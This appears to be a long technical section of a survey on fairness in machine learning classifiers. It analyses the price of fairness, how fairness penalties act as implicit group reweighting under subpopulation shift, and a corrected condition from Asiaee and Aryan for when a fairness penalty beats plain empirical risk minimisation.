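A rule that gives everyone the same label satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. If p is the base rate of the whole target population, the better of the two constant rules has an error rate of min(p, 1 − p). The best fair model can do no worse, as long as the family includes constant rules, so

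Δ_fair ≤ min(p, 1 − p) − lowest target risk of any model.

In the example with base rates of 30% and 10%, the upper bound on the price of fairness is 28 points when group 1 is a tenth of the target population and 20 points when it is half. The actual price is well below the bound in both cases, at 2 points and 10 points respectively.

The ceiling is most useful when positives are rare or the best model is weak. If 2% of the target population is positive, the price of fairness cannot exceed 2 percentage points of error. This limit is not very reassuring, because it is guaranteed by a rule that never finds a positive case. For the 900/100 file, where the base rates were 50% and 20%, p is 35% on the even target. If model B, with a 17% error rate, were the best model available, the price could be at most 18 points.

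Labelling everyone negative does not satisfy risk parity, because it produces error rates of 50% and 20% in those two groups. Labelling each person by a fair coin toss gives every group an error rate of 50%. The price of fairness under risk parity is therefore at most 0.5 minus the lowest target risk, provided the family allows random choices.

### Alignment between label and group

Many classifiers may not use the group as an input, although other features may partly reveal it. Menon and Williamson explain the price of fairness in this setting by comparing two probabilities predicted from the same features x. One is η(x), the probability of a positive label, and the other is the probability that the person belongs to group 1.

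To minimise the error rate alone, a classifier should label a case positive when η(x) is above one half. Under demographic parity, the best rule has the form

η(x) > 1/2 + s × (probability of group 1 given x − share of group 1),

where s sets the strength and direction of the correction. If group 1 receives too many positive labels, s is positive, and cases that look more typical of group 1 face a higher threshold. Cases that reveal nothing about the group keep the usual one.

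The price depends on which cases' predicted labels the correction changes. Reversing a case's predicted label raises the chance of a mistake by |2η(x) − 1|, which is 0.02 for a case with a 51% chance of being positive and 0.9 for one with a 95% chance. If the best fair rule makes no random choices, Δ_fair is the average of this increase over the whole population, counting unchanged cases as zero. The price is high when the features that strongly predict the label also strongly predict the group, a relationship Menon and Williamson call alignment. If the features carry no information about the group, every classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity, and the price is zero.

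In one of their illustrations, a threshold t controls how closely group and label align. The single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to group 1 when x is above t. At t = 0, the label and the group coincide, and exact demographic parity lowers accuracy by 50 points, as much as random guessing would. At t = 0.5, group 1 is a quarter of the population and entirely positive, while a third of group 0 is positive. The price of fairness is then (1 − 1/3) × 1/4, or about 17 points.

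### Access to the group and the choice of model family

Suppose the base rates are again 30% and 10%, but the group is no longer an input. Suppose also that the remaining features determine the label and carry no other information about the group. Any classifier then has the same true positive rate, T, in both groups, and the same false positive rate, F. It labels as positive a share 0.3T + 0.7F of group 0 and 0.1T + 0.9F of group 1. These shares are equal only if T = F, which means that the predictions are independent of the labels. The best such rule labels everyone negative, so the price reaches the ceiling.

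| Group 1's share of the target | Price with the group as an input | Price without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 points | 28 points |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 20 points |

If the classifier can use group membership, it can equalise the rates by adjusting its predictions in one group and keeping its perfect predictions in the other. Otherwise, it can equalise them only by discarding everything it has learned about the label.

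Developers cannot always let a classifier use a person's group, even when doing so would lower the price of fairness. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* that using the group amounts to learning a different classifier for each group, so two people with otherwise identical features may receive different labels. This can be disparate treatment, a form of discrimination that US law restricts. Fallah and colleagues note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and that common interpretations of it also rule out separate models for different groups.

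Giving models access to the group is one way to enrich the model family. A richer family can lower both terms in the definition of Δ_fair, so the price of fairness may rise or fall. In the table, access to the group lowers the price because the unconstrained model was already perfect without it. A family of only constant rules has a price of zero, and adding a perfect classifier raises the price to between 2 and 28 points, depending on the mix and on access to the group. A low price may therefore mean only that the models are too weak to benefit from breaking the fairness rule.

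### Tolerance and criterion

Few developers require exact equality. If the positive rates in the base-rate example may differ by up to α, with α below 0.2, the price becomes

(0.2 − α) × min(π_tgt, 1 − π_tgt).

On an evenly split target, a 5-point tolerance on the difference between the groups' rates reduces the price of fairness from 10 points to 7.5. The four-fifths rule, which limits the ratio of the rates instead, reduces it to 7 points, because the solution with the lowest price keeps group 0's rate at 30% and raises group 1's to 24%.

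The savings are proportional to α here only because the labels are certain. Menon and Williamson prove that when the criterion limits a difference in positive rates, the price is a convex function of the required fairness. The last step to exact equality therefore adds at least as much to the price, per point of gap removed, as any earlier step. The price is zero once the allowed gap is as large as that of the best unconstrained classifier. Sakata and Fukuchi derive the matching result for relaxing a requirement, where the accuracy gained is the average of |2η − 1| over the cases whose labels change. Their training method reshapes the features so that scores in the affected range move close to the fairest classifier's cut-off. A slight relaxation then changes many labels and recovers more accuracy.

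Equalised odds includes the requirement of equal opportunity, so its price of fairness is at least as high. Neither criterion's price is always higher or always lower than that of demographic parity. Demographic parity has the highest price of the three when base rates differ and prediction is nearly perfect, but all three had a price of zero in the case where all scores were 0.3 or 0.1.

The price of risk parity depends on the target mix in a different way. In the earlier example, the two groups share a best rule with R0 = 0.10 and R1 = 0.30. Nothing can lower R1, so the only way to equalise the risks is to make predictions worse for group 0, for example by reversing a random quarter of them, with no improvement for group 1. The price is 0.2 (1 − π_tgt), which is 18 percentage points when group 1 is a tenth of the target and 10 when it is half.

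The requirement is more reasonable when each group does better under its own best model. Fallah and colleagues analyse this situation for a single linear model that serves both groups, with squared error as the loss. Suppose that the features vary equally in both groups and that the outcomes are equally noisy. Let K be the extra squared error that either group would suffer under the other group's best model. The coefficients that minimise the target risk lie a fraction π_tgt of the way from group 0's best coefficients to group 1's. The cheapest model with equal group risks lies exactly halfway, so its effective group weight, the weight at which plain weighted training would produce it, is one half. From their formula for excess risk, the price is

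Δ_fair = K (π_tgt − 1/2)².

This is 0.16K when group 1 is a tenth of the target and zero when the target is evenly split. Moving from a 900/100 mix to an even one therefore lowers the price of risk parity in both of these cases, but it raised the price of demographic parity from 2 points to 10 in the base-rate example. A developer who hopes to offset mismatch loss with a fairness penalty has a reason to prefer a criterion whose price falls as the target becomes more balanced.

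### Estimating the price from data

The price of fairness depends on the true distribution of scores, which developers can only estimate. Menon and Williamson suggest fitting one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combining their outputs with the threshold formula. Developers can then see the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by varying the strength of the correction, without retraining either model.

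*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that needs no features, only each record's group and its soft label, an estimate of the probability that the record is positive. The method estimates the group shares from one part of the data and uses them to set the cut-offs for a given strength of correction. It then applies these cut-offs to the other part and averages the records' chances of error. For a record with soft label c, this chance is 1 − c if the rule labels it positive and c otherwise. Searching over correction strengths gives the error rate at any desired gap in positive rates or true positive rates. With no correction, the method estimates the lowest error rate of any classifier. Subtracting this from the error rate at the desired gap gives an estimate of Δ_fair for classifiers with access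 to the group.

To apply the method under subpopulation shift, a developer would have to replace the sample's group shares with the target shares in both the cut-offs and the averages. The soft labels would remain valid.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on Adult, and on CIFAR-10H, a set of images labeled by many people. Over five runs, their estimated error was lower than the error of three competing methods for training fair classifiers, as it should be for an estimate of the best possible result. It also varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, computes its own bound on the trade-off and gave lower errors than their estimate in almost all the demographic parity comparisons. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to MIFPO's substitute objective, which can fall below the true limit.

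The test on Adult cannot show how close the estimate is to the truth. Its soft labels came from a logistic regression, so the curve describes a population in which that model's probabilities are exactly right. If the model is overconfident, the estimated errors will be too low, and the price may be wrong in either direction. When the method of Xian and colleagues uses imperfect scores for two classes, its error rate can exceed the best fair error rate by up to twice the average error in the scores. Scores that are off by 2 percentage points on average could add up to 4 points to an apparent price, which is twice the true price in the base-rate example with a 10% minority.

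Sample size is another limit. To guarantee an estimated error rate within 1 point of the truth with 95% confidence, the bound of Sharma and colleagues requires about 860,000 records for the averages alone. The Adult dataset has 48,842. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error is probably much smaller. The main difficulty is still the small number of records in the rarest group. In the analysis by Xian and colleagues, the error of a fitted fair classifier shrinks with the square root of that number. With only 100 records, uncertainty of several points is normal, and a price of fairness of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from zero.

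Fallah and colleagues calculate this kind of loss for their linear model. If the developer knows how the features vary in each group and that variation is equal, the expected extra loss in large samples is approximately

d σ² (λ²/n1 + (1 − λ)²/n0),

where d is again the number of features and σ² the noise variance. This is almost the same as the variance term in Holstege and colleagues' regression. With 15 features and the 900/100 file, the extra loss at λ = 0.5 is about 4% of the noise variance. On an even target, the true price of risk parity in this model is zero, so any apparent cost of that size would come entirely from the shortage of data.

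A developer who must also estimate how the features vary faces a second source of error, which grows with the squared distance between the two groups' best coefficients. Estimation is therefore hardest when the groups differ most, which is also when the price of fairness on an uneven target, K (π_tgt − 1/2)², is highest.

The fitted model may also miss the intended fairness level. Near the minimum of the weighted average of the two groups' risks, a small change in the coefficients barely changes the average, but it can lower one group's risk and raise the other's by much more. Fallah and colleagues show that, in large samples with equally varying features, each group has about an even chance of a lower risk under the fitted model than under the ideal one, though both groups cannot have a lower risk at once.

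In their simulations with a fixed total number of records and known feature variation, loss was lowest when one group supplied 71% of the records, close to the 73% that the theory predicted from that group's weight and the spread of its features. When the method also had to estimate the variation, the best division moved towards equal numbers as the groups' coefficients grew further apart. For a developer with 900 records from one group and 100 from the other, this suggests collecting the next records from the smaller group, especially if the two groups seem to need different models.

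## How a fairness penalty changes the weight of each group

A fairness penalty may make the existing records from a smaller group count for more, which could help a developer who can't collect new ones. Whether it does depends on the effective group weight, λ_fair, which is the group 1 weight at which plain weighted training would give the same model as the penalty. Asiaee and Aryan use λ_fair in their condition for a fairness method to beat ERM, but they don't say how to find it. One line of algebra gives λ_fair for a penalty on the gap in group risks, but for demographic parity there is usually no such weight.

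### Penalties on the gap in group risks

Suppose group 1 has the higher risk, and add κ(R1 − R0) to the training risk. Collecting terms gives

(1 − π_tr) R0 + π_tr R1 + κ(R1 − R0) = (1 − π_tr − κ) R0 + (π_tr + κ) R1.

The penalized objective is identical to weighted training with λ = π_tr + κ. In the 900/100 example, κ = 0.4 gives λ = 0.5, which is importance weighting for the even target. The penalty selects model B over model A once κ passes 1/15. At that point λ = 1/10 + 1/15 = 1/6, which is also the threshold for reweighting to select B. Because the objectives are identical, the penalty has the same variance as importance weighting.

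Developers usually penalise the size of the gap, |R1 − R0|, rather than the signed difference. In a convex problem, λ then rises with κ only until the two risks are equal. Increasing κ further has no effect, because more weight on group 1 would open a gap in the other direction.

A squared penalty, (κ/2)(R1 − R0)², works more gradually. Its gradient is κ(R1 − R0)(∇R1 − ∇R0), which is the gradient of the signed penalty multiplied by the current gap. At the solution, therefore,

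λ = π_tr + κ(R1 − R0).

If the losses are convex and λ lies between 0 and 1, weighted training at this λ gives the same model. The gap on the right-hand side shrinks as λ grows, so each increase in κ has less effect than the one before. In the linear model of Fallah and colleagues, where both groups have equally noisy outcomes, the gap at λ is K(1 − 2λ), so λ = (π_tr + κK)/(1 + 2κK). With π_tr = 0.1 and K = 1, λ is 0.37 at κ = 1 and 0.46 at κ = 4, and it never passes 0.5.

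The same formula applies to variance penalties, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) recommends for training on data from several sources. With two groups, the variance of the risks is a quarter of the squared gap between them.

### When the majority's weight turns negative

In the 900/100 example, λ exceeds 1 when κ exceeds 0.9. The coefficient of R0 is then negative, so mistakes on group 0 lower the training objective.

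Group 1's risk can stay higher than group 0's even when training ignores group 0, because group 1's outcomes may be harder to predict. For example, if the noise variance in the same linear model with K = 1 is 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1, the risks are R0 = 1 + λ² and R1 = 3 + (1 − λ)².

| Training | κ | λ | R0 | R1 | Risk on an even target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 3.81 | 2.41 |
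| Balanced weights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| Group 1 only | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Equal risks | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Both groups' errors increase as λ goes from 1 to 1.5. The model with equal risks has the same error on group 1 as the model with balanced weights, but 2.6 times the error on group 0. Stopping at κ = 0.4 lowers the target risk by 0.16 compared with ERM, while raising κ until the gap between the groups' risks closes leaves the target risk 0.84 above ERM.

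The signed penalty is more dangerous if the model can change its predictions for group 0 alone. Past κ = 0.9, the objective is then lowest when the model makes as many mistakes as possible on group 0. With log loss and no regulariser, the objective may have no minimum, because confident mistakes can increase R0 without limit. Absolute and squared penalties avoid this because increasing R0 lowers the penalty only until R0 equals R1.

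Some methods allow negative weights on purpose. *REx* includes a version that minimises the worst weighted sum of risks, where the weights add up to one but may be negative, to prepare for data more extreme than any mixture of the training sources. As the lower limit on the weights falls towards minus infinity, the method forces all the risks to be equal. Subpopulation shift doesn't require preparing for such extreme data, because every target population is a mixture of the two groups. The correct weight for unlimited data therefore always lies between 0 and 1.

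### Demographic parity moves the cut-offs

Suppose the penalty now acts on the groups' rates of positive predictions, P0 and P1, and group 1 has the lower rate. Training minimises the error rate plus κ(P0 − P1). The classifier sees each person's group and can use any rule. The true probability that a person is positive is s, and the training shares of groups 0 and 1 are π_0 and π_1.

Consider people in group 1 with score s. Labelling them positive adds π_1(1 − s) to the error rate, per unit of group 1, and reduces the penalty by κ. Labelling them negative adds π_1 s. The positive label is better when

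π_1(1 − s) − κ < π_1 s, that is, when s > 1/2 − κ/(2π_1).

In group 0 the penalty has the opposite sign, so the cut-off is 1/2 + κ/(2π_0). *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives cut-offs of the same form. With κ = 0.036 in the 900/100 example, the cut-offs are 0.32 for group 1 and 0.52 for group 0, the same as the best fair cut-offs given earlier for that mix.

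*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that giving the smaller group the larger shift preserves accuracy on the training mix. If scores near the cut-offs have a uniform density of 1 in both groups, a shift of Δ raises a group's error by Δ². Group 0's error then rises by 0.04 percentage points and group 1's by 3.24.

No group weight can reproduce these cut-offs, because weighted training multiplies all of a group's losses by the same number, which leaves that group's best cut-off at one half. The parity penalty changes how much false positives count relative to false negatives within each group.

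Equal opportunity also changes the cut-offs, but by a factor that depends on the number of positives. Let p_1 and p_0 be the shares of all training records that are positives from group 1 and from group 0, or 0.02 and 0.45 in the file. A penalty of κ times the gap in true positive rates, with group 1 behind, gives cut-offs of

p_1/(2p_1 + κ) in group 1 and p_0/(2p_0 − κ) in group 0.

At κ = 0.02 these are 0.33 and 0.51. Menon and Williamson find the same contrast for classifiers that don't see the group, where the correction is additive for demographic parity and multiplicative for equal opportunity. *FairRR* (2024) lists the corrections for both criteria and for equal false positive rates.

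### The reductions method

Most families of models can't set a separate cut-off for each group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* turns fair training into a series of ordinary weighted training problems, so the method works for any family with a weighted training algorithm.

The method first gives each record two costs, one for predicting 0 and one for predicting 1. Without a fairness term, a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs 0. A demographic parity constraint adds δ_0 to the cost of a positive prediction in group 0 and δ_1 in group 1, where

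π_0 δ_0 + π_1 δ_1 = 0.

Each record's weight is the absolute difference between the losses for its two possible predictions, and its training label is the prediction with the lower loss.

The penalty with κ = 0.036 corresponds to δ_0 = κ/π_0 = 0.04 and δ_1 = −κ/π_1 = −0.36. For a truly positive record in group 1, a negative prediction costs 1 and a positive one costs −0.36, so the weight is 1.36. The four weights are:

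| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Group 1 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

If δ_1 fell below −1, a positive prediction would have a lower loss than a negative one even for truly negative people in group 1. The method would then train on those people's records as if they were positive.

Nobody knows the right adjustments in advance, so the algorithm alternates two steps. It increases the adjustments for constraints violated by the classifiers trained so far, then trains a new classifier on the reweighted records. It stops when neither step can improve the objective by more than a set amount. The final model makes each prediction with a classifier drawn at random from all the rounds.

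Earlier, no penalty coefficient selected model C, even though it met a limit of 0.20 on the gap in group risks. Randomising solves this problem. Using model A 58% of the time and model B otherwise also gives a gap of 0.20, with a sample risk of 0.137 compared with C's 0.145. On the even target, however, the mixture has a higher risk than C, at 0.217 compared with 0.205. The method finds the best fair classifier for the training mix unless the developer also corrects the group weights.

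With two groups, a developer can replace the alternating search with a grid search. Demographic parity needs only one number, because δ_1 determines δ_0. Equalised odds needs two, one for each true label. The reductions paper notes that the equalised odds grid also contains Kamiran and Calders' weights for demographic parity. In the 900/100 file, adjustments of −1.35 for group 1's positives and about −0.34 for its negatives reproduce their weights of 2.35 and 0.66.

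On four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, the reductions method generally matched or beat three older approaches. The test records were a random quarter of each dataset, so on average they had the same group mix as the training records. The results therefore measure the trade-off without any shift in group mix.

### Does a parity penalty upweight the minority?

Asiaee and Aryan state that a demographic parity penalty implicitly raises the minority's weight in the loss when base rates differ. They present this as an empirical observation and don't derive it. The claim is somewhat intuitive because the penalty compares one rate per group, so each prediction in group 1 affects the penalty nine times as much as one in group 0.

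With the reductions weights at κ = 0.036, group 1's 20 positives weigh 27.2 in total and its 80 negatives weigh 51.2. The group's total weight falls from 100 to 78.4 while group 0's stays at 900, so group 1's share drops from 10% to 8%.

In general, if a parity penalty favours positive predictions in group 1, the group's total weight changes by a factor of

1 − (κ/π_1)(1 − 2b),

where b is its base rate and κ is at most π_1. The total falls when fewer than half of the group are positive and rises when more than half are. If the penalty discourages positive predictions in the group, the signs reverse. A parity penalty raises a group's total weight only if it favours that group's more common label.

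The group risks are a second check. In the earlier example with base rates of 30% and 10%, weighted training gives a perfect classifier at any λ. A parity penalty on the 900/100 mix doesn't change that classifier until κ exceeds 0.1. Above that value, the classifier mislabels a fifth of group 1. More weight on group 1 would have protected that group from such errors.

Still, the observation is sometimes right about the direction. The earlier comparison gave model A 40 mistakes on group 1 but didn't separate false positives from false negatives. Suppose A labels half of group 0 positive and, as a first case, misses all 20 positives in group 1 and wrongly accepts 20 negatives. Its positive rates are then 50% and 20%, a gap of 30 points, while B's gap is 18. A parity penalty selects B once κ passes 0.13, as a higher weight on group 1 would.

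Suppose instead that A misses 6 positives and wrongly accepts 34 negatives. It still makes 40 mistakes, but its positive rate in group 1 is 48% and its parity gap is only 2 points. Training with a parity penalty of any strength then still selects A, although B would make far fewer mistakes on the target. When group 1 has the lower positive rate, a parity penalty can correct missed positives there, but it tends to keep or even add wrongly accepted negatives.

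The claim fits equal opportunity better. When group 1 has the lower true positive rate, that penalty adds exactly κ to the group's share of the total weight, so κ = 0.02 raises the share from 10% to 12%. But all the extra weight goes to the group's positives. Reaching a share of 50% would take κ = 0.4, and each positive in group 1 would then count 21 times. A classifier that takes group as an input would accept anyone in group 1 with a score above about 0.05, but only people with scores above 0.9 in group 0. A penalty on the signed gap would produce these thresholds, while a penalty on the size of the gap would stop moving the thresholds once the true positive rates were equal.

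### Separate weights for each label

*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) makes the link between penalties and weights explicit for equalised odds. It uses a result from *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) about training against the worst group weights near an even split. Over all weights within a distance of that split set by ρ, the highest weighted loss equals the average of the group losses plus √ρ times their standard deviation.

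With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so this is a gap penalty with κ = √ρ/2. The worst weights are

1/2 + √ρ/2 for the group with the higher loss and 1/2 − √ρ/2 for the other.

At ρ = 0.64 they are 0.9 and 0.1. Above ρ = 1, the group with the lower loss gets a negative weight.

Jung and colleagues apply this separately to the positive and the negative records, so each label has its own pair of weights. A penalty on both error rates can give more weight to group 1 among positives and to group 0 among negatives. Model B, for example, has equal true positive rates but more false positives in group 1, so only the weights on negative records need to differ.

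The weights depend on which group has the higher loss, and with two groups the size of the gap has no effect. When the losses are nearly equal, a small fluctuation can therefore swap the groups' weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Jung and colleagues saw this kind of oscillation and reduced it by averaging old and new weights, with smaller updates as training went on. On COMPAS, the more accurate group's weight among positives briefly fell below zero and then settled, and the accuracy gap nearly disappeared in both training and test data.

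The equivalence is exact when there are two groups and the error rate is used. With more groups, the ratio between the largest gap and the standard deviation varies from model to model, so the method penalises only an approximation of the gap. In practice, Jung and colleagues also train on a smooth loss and use the error rate only to set the weights. On all the datasets in their comparison, this still worked better than penalising a smooth version of the gap directly.

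Their method starts by giving every combination of group and label equal weight, instead of using the sample's proportions. In the 900/100 file, this would raise group 1's weight to 0.5 before the penalty has any effect. It would also make each positive in group 1 count four times as much as each negative, as if the group's base rate were 50% instead of 20%. If such a method beat ERM on a target population with equal groups, the starting weights alone could explain the gain. The experiments give every competing method the same balanced loss, so the starting weights can't explain differences between them.

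### Defining λ_fair when no weight matches

Comparing gradients shows which penalties match a change in group weight. Let g be the gradient of R1 − R0 and h the gradient of the fairness gap, both at the penalised solution. Changing the group weight from π_tr to λ adds (λ − π_tr)g to the gradient of the training risk, and the penalty adds κh. These terms can be equal only if h is a multiple of g. For risk parity, h = g. For demographic parity, h is the gradient of P0 − P1, which generally points in a different direction.

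The closest match, in the sense of the smallest leftover gradient, is

λ_fair = π_tr + κ (h · g)/‖g‖².

For risk parity, λ_fair reduces to π_tr + κ. If h · g is negative, the penalty moves weight away from group 1. If h · g is zero, no part of the penalty acts like reweighting. The angle between h and g measures how much of the penalty's effect λ_fair accounts for, so a developer who reports λ_fair should also report the angle.

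One alternative is to train models at many weights λ and choose the λ whose model has parameters closest to the fair model's. This suits Asiaee and Aryan's theory, which bounds the distance between parameters. But the chosen λ then depends on units, because measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes which parameter differences look large. Comparing the models' predictions avoids this problem.

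A better choice for predicting target risk is the λ whose model has the same gap R1 − R0 as the fair model. Suppose a parity penalty produces group risks of 0.16 and 0.22. Model B has group risks of 0.14 and 0.20, so its gap is also 0.06, and any λ that selects B is a match. The fair model's risk is 0.02 higher than B's in both groups, and therefore 0.02 higher on any target mix. Matching on the gap separates the penalty's effect on the balance between groups from the added risk that no change in the mix can remove.

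Such a match may not exist. When one rule is best for both groups, every λ gives the same model and therefore the same gap, so a fair model with a different gap has no effective group weight.

### Adult: a penalty in the wrong direction

A risk parity penalty helps an underrepresented group only if that group has the higher risk. In the Adult dataset, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, women are the rarer group but have the lower error rate, so a penalty based on sex would not help them. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that a logistic regression is 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, so its accuracy for men must be below 85%. Accuracy for Black people is 91.4%, so a penalty based on race would not help them either.

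Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found the same order with a random forest that didn't use sex as a feature. The error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, with a 95% margin of 6.9 points.

In one of their tests on Adult, Asiaee and Aryan train on samples with 10% women for a target with 50%. With women as group 1, R1 − R0 is negative, and a penalty on the size of the gap gives women a weight of λ = 0.1 − κ. This weight reaches zero at κ = 0.1 if the gap hasn't closed by then. It is then 0.5 below the target share instead of 0.4, which raises the bound on the mismatch loss by 56%. A squared penalty lowers women's weight more slowly, and if the gap stayed at 8.5 points, the weight would reach zero at κ of about 1.2.

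Much of the gap comes from the task itself. Ding and colleagues point out that $50,000 was at the 89th percentile of women's incomes in 1994, so a rule that labels every woman a low earner is already about 89% accurate. Chen and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to estimate the lowest error any predictor could achieve, which they put between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. If those ranges are right, risk parity requires predictions for women to be less accurate than the data allow.

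The two kinds of mistake point in opposite directions:

| Error rate in the random forest | Women | Men | Records that gain weight under a penalty on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners labelled as low earners | 44.8% | 38.8% | High-earning women |
| Low earners labelled as high earners | 3.3% | 11.1% | Low-earning men |

An equal opportunity penalty would therefore move weight towards women, though the evidence for this is weak. The margins of error are 6.4 points for women and 2.6 for men, so the 6-point gap could be due to chance. The gap fell by 40% when Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, and they estimate that about 4 points would remain with unlimited data.

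Demographic parity, the criterion in Asiaee and Aryan's experiments, rewards positive predictions for women, and only about 11% of women are positive. A penalty of 0.036 at a 10% training share lowers women's total weight by 28%, according to the formula for total weight. The record weights depend on the groups in the training file, not on the classifier's inputs, so this holds even though the features Asiaee and Aryan list for Adult don't include sex. Their classifier can't set separate cut-offs for men and women, so it has to raise women's positive rate through features that differ between the sexes, such as working hours.

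Ding and colleagues call Adult's accuracy pattern atypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. On data where they do, a risk parity penalty would more often shift weight in the right direction, toward those groups. Developers can check the direction before adding the penalty by comparing the ERM model's risk on each group in held-out records.

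## The condition under which the fairness penalty wins

A fairness penalty beats ERM when it removes more target risk than it adds. Asiaee and Aryan express this as an exact identity with three terms. One is the price of fairness, Δ_fair. Another is ERM's excess, the amount by which its target risk exceeds that of the best model in the family. The last is the fair model's own excess, which counts from the best model that meets the fairness criterion. Together they give

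fair model's target risk − ERM's target risk = Δ_fair + fair model's own excess − ERM's excess.

The fair model therefore wins if and only if ERM's excess is larger than Δ_fair plus the fair model's excess. This follows directly from the definitions, so it holds for any loss, sample size or kind of shift.

Models A, B and C from the 900/100 example have target risks of 0.250, 0.170 and 0.205. ERM selects A, so its excess risk over B, the best of the three, is 0.080. If a constraint caps the gap in group risks at 0.10, only B qualifies. The price of fairness and the fair model's excess are then both zero, and the fair model's target risk is 0.080 lower than ERM's. If the cap is 0.20, B and C both qualify. The price is still zero because B qualifies, but training on the 900/100 mix selects C. The fair model's excess is then 0.035, which reduces its advantage over ERM to 0.045.

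In the example, this whole excess of 0.035 comes from ranking the fair models by the wrong group weights, so more data would not remove it, although Asiaee and Aryan's term for it, "estimation gap", suggests that it would. ERM's excess also combines two things, mismatch loss and sampling noise. A penalty could therefore beat ERM even without any shift, if it happened to reduce the sampling noise in a model fitted to few records.

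### A rule based on the effective group weight

Nobody knows the best models in advance, so the identity can't tell a developer whether to add a penalty. Asiaee and Aryan's Corollary 5.2 tries to fill this gap with the bound on mismatch loss, C_bias(λ − π_tgt)². ERM trains at λ = π_tr, which limits its excess to C_bias(π_tr − π_tgt)² plus a variance term. For the fair model they substitute the effective group weight λ_fair and add the price, which gives C_bias(λ_fair − π_tgt)² + Δ_fair plus another variance term. They then drop both variance terms and predict a win when the fair model's bound is the lower one:

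C_bias(λ_fair − π_tgt)² + Δ_fair < C_bias(π_tr − π_tgt)².

The corollary prints the solution as

|λ_fair − π_tgt| < |π_tr − π_tgt| − √(Δ_fair/C_bias).

To beat ERM, the penalty must bring the group weight closer to the target share than ERM does, and the required margin grows with the price of fairness.

The printed solution contains an algebra error, because it takes the square root of each term separately. Solving the inequality correctly gives a wider range:

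|λ_fair − π_tgt| < √((π_tr − π_tgt)² − Δ_fair/C_bias).

The table compares the two for shares of 0.1 and 0.5 and C_bias = 1.

| Δ_fair | Winning λ_fair, as printed | Winning λ_fair, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 0.04 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 0.09 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.16 | none | none |

The two versions agree when the price of fairness is zero and when it equals the bound on ERM's mismatch loss. Between those values, the printed rule excludes penalties that its premises allow.

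Correcting the algebra leaves a more serious problem, which is that both sides of the inequality are upper bounds, and the model with the lower bound need not have the lower risk. A proof that the fair model wins would need a lower bound on ERM's excess, which Asiaee and Aryan don't have. In the logistic regression example with C_bias = 12.5, the bound is 2 for ERM and 0.5 for a penalty with λ_fair = 0.3, so the inequality predicts a win at any price of fairness below 1.5. But a model that gives everyone a probability of one half satisfies demographic parity and has a log loss of 0.69, so the price can't exceed 0.69, and the inequality would predict a win for every demographic parity penalty with that effective weight.

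The assumption about the fair model is doubtful too. When λ_fair is exact, the penalised model is the same as the weighted model, and the mismatch loss at λ_fair is already its whole excess, so adding Δ_fair counts the price of fairness twice. In the linear model of Fallah and colleagues, the mismatch loss is exactly K(λ − π_tgt)², so exact risk parity, which corresponds to λ = 1/2, has a price of K(π_tgt − 1/2)². With a training share of 0.1, risk parity beats ERM whenever the target share is above 0.30. Counting the price twice raises this threshold to 0.33, and the printed algebra raises it to 0.37. The printed rule also predicts that risk parity loses to ERM when the target share is above 0.9, where it wins by a wide margin.

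When no group weight matches the penalty, the assumption can fail in the other direction. With base rates of 30% and 10% again and features that determine every label, a perfect classifier is best at any group weight. There is then no mismatch loss, and the assumption limits the fair model's excess to Δ_fair. Training with demographic parity on the 900/100 mix produces a rule that accepts 30% of each group. On a target that is 90% group 1, this rule mislabels 18% of people, while the best fair rule mislabels 2%. The example uses the error rate, which the corollary's smoothness condition excludes, but the cause is more general. A constraint can create a trade-off between the groups where unconstrained training has none, and the training mix then determines which group the rule fits better.

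Dropping the variance terms also makes the penalty look better than it is when it moves weight towards a small group. In the 29-feature regression from the discussion of shrinkage weighting, moving from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.5 removes a mismatch loss of 0.160 but lowers the total error by only 0.107. The penalty therefore wins only if any further loss it causes is less than 0.107. With more than 89 features, importance weighting does worse than ERM on the same data, so a penalty with the same effective weight would lose even if the price of fairness were zero.

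The corollary is therefore a reasonable guide to which factors matter, but I would not trust it to predict which method will do better, because its constants are too loose and λ_fair is often undefined.

### An exact threshold for risk parity

Risk parity allows a simpler comparison, which needs neither λ_fair nor any constants. A model with the same risk c in both groups has risk c on every target mix. If the majority's share of the target is m, ERM's target risk is m R0 + (1 − m) R1. When R1 is larger than R0, the fair model therefore wins if

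m < (R1 − c)/(R1 − R0).

This is Theorem 3.2 of Maity and colleagues. Suppose ERM has an error rate of 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, and the fair model has 22% in both. The fair model then has a lower error rate than ERM only if the majority makes up less than 0.08/0.20 = 40% of the target. On an evenly split target, the fair model's error rate is 22% and ERM's is 20%. If the fair model's error rate were 32% in both groups, it would be worse than ERM in each group and therefore on any target mix.

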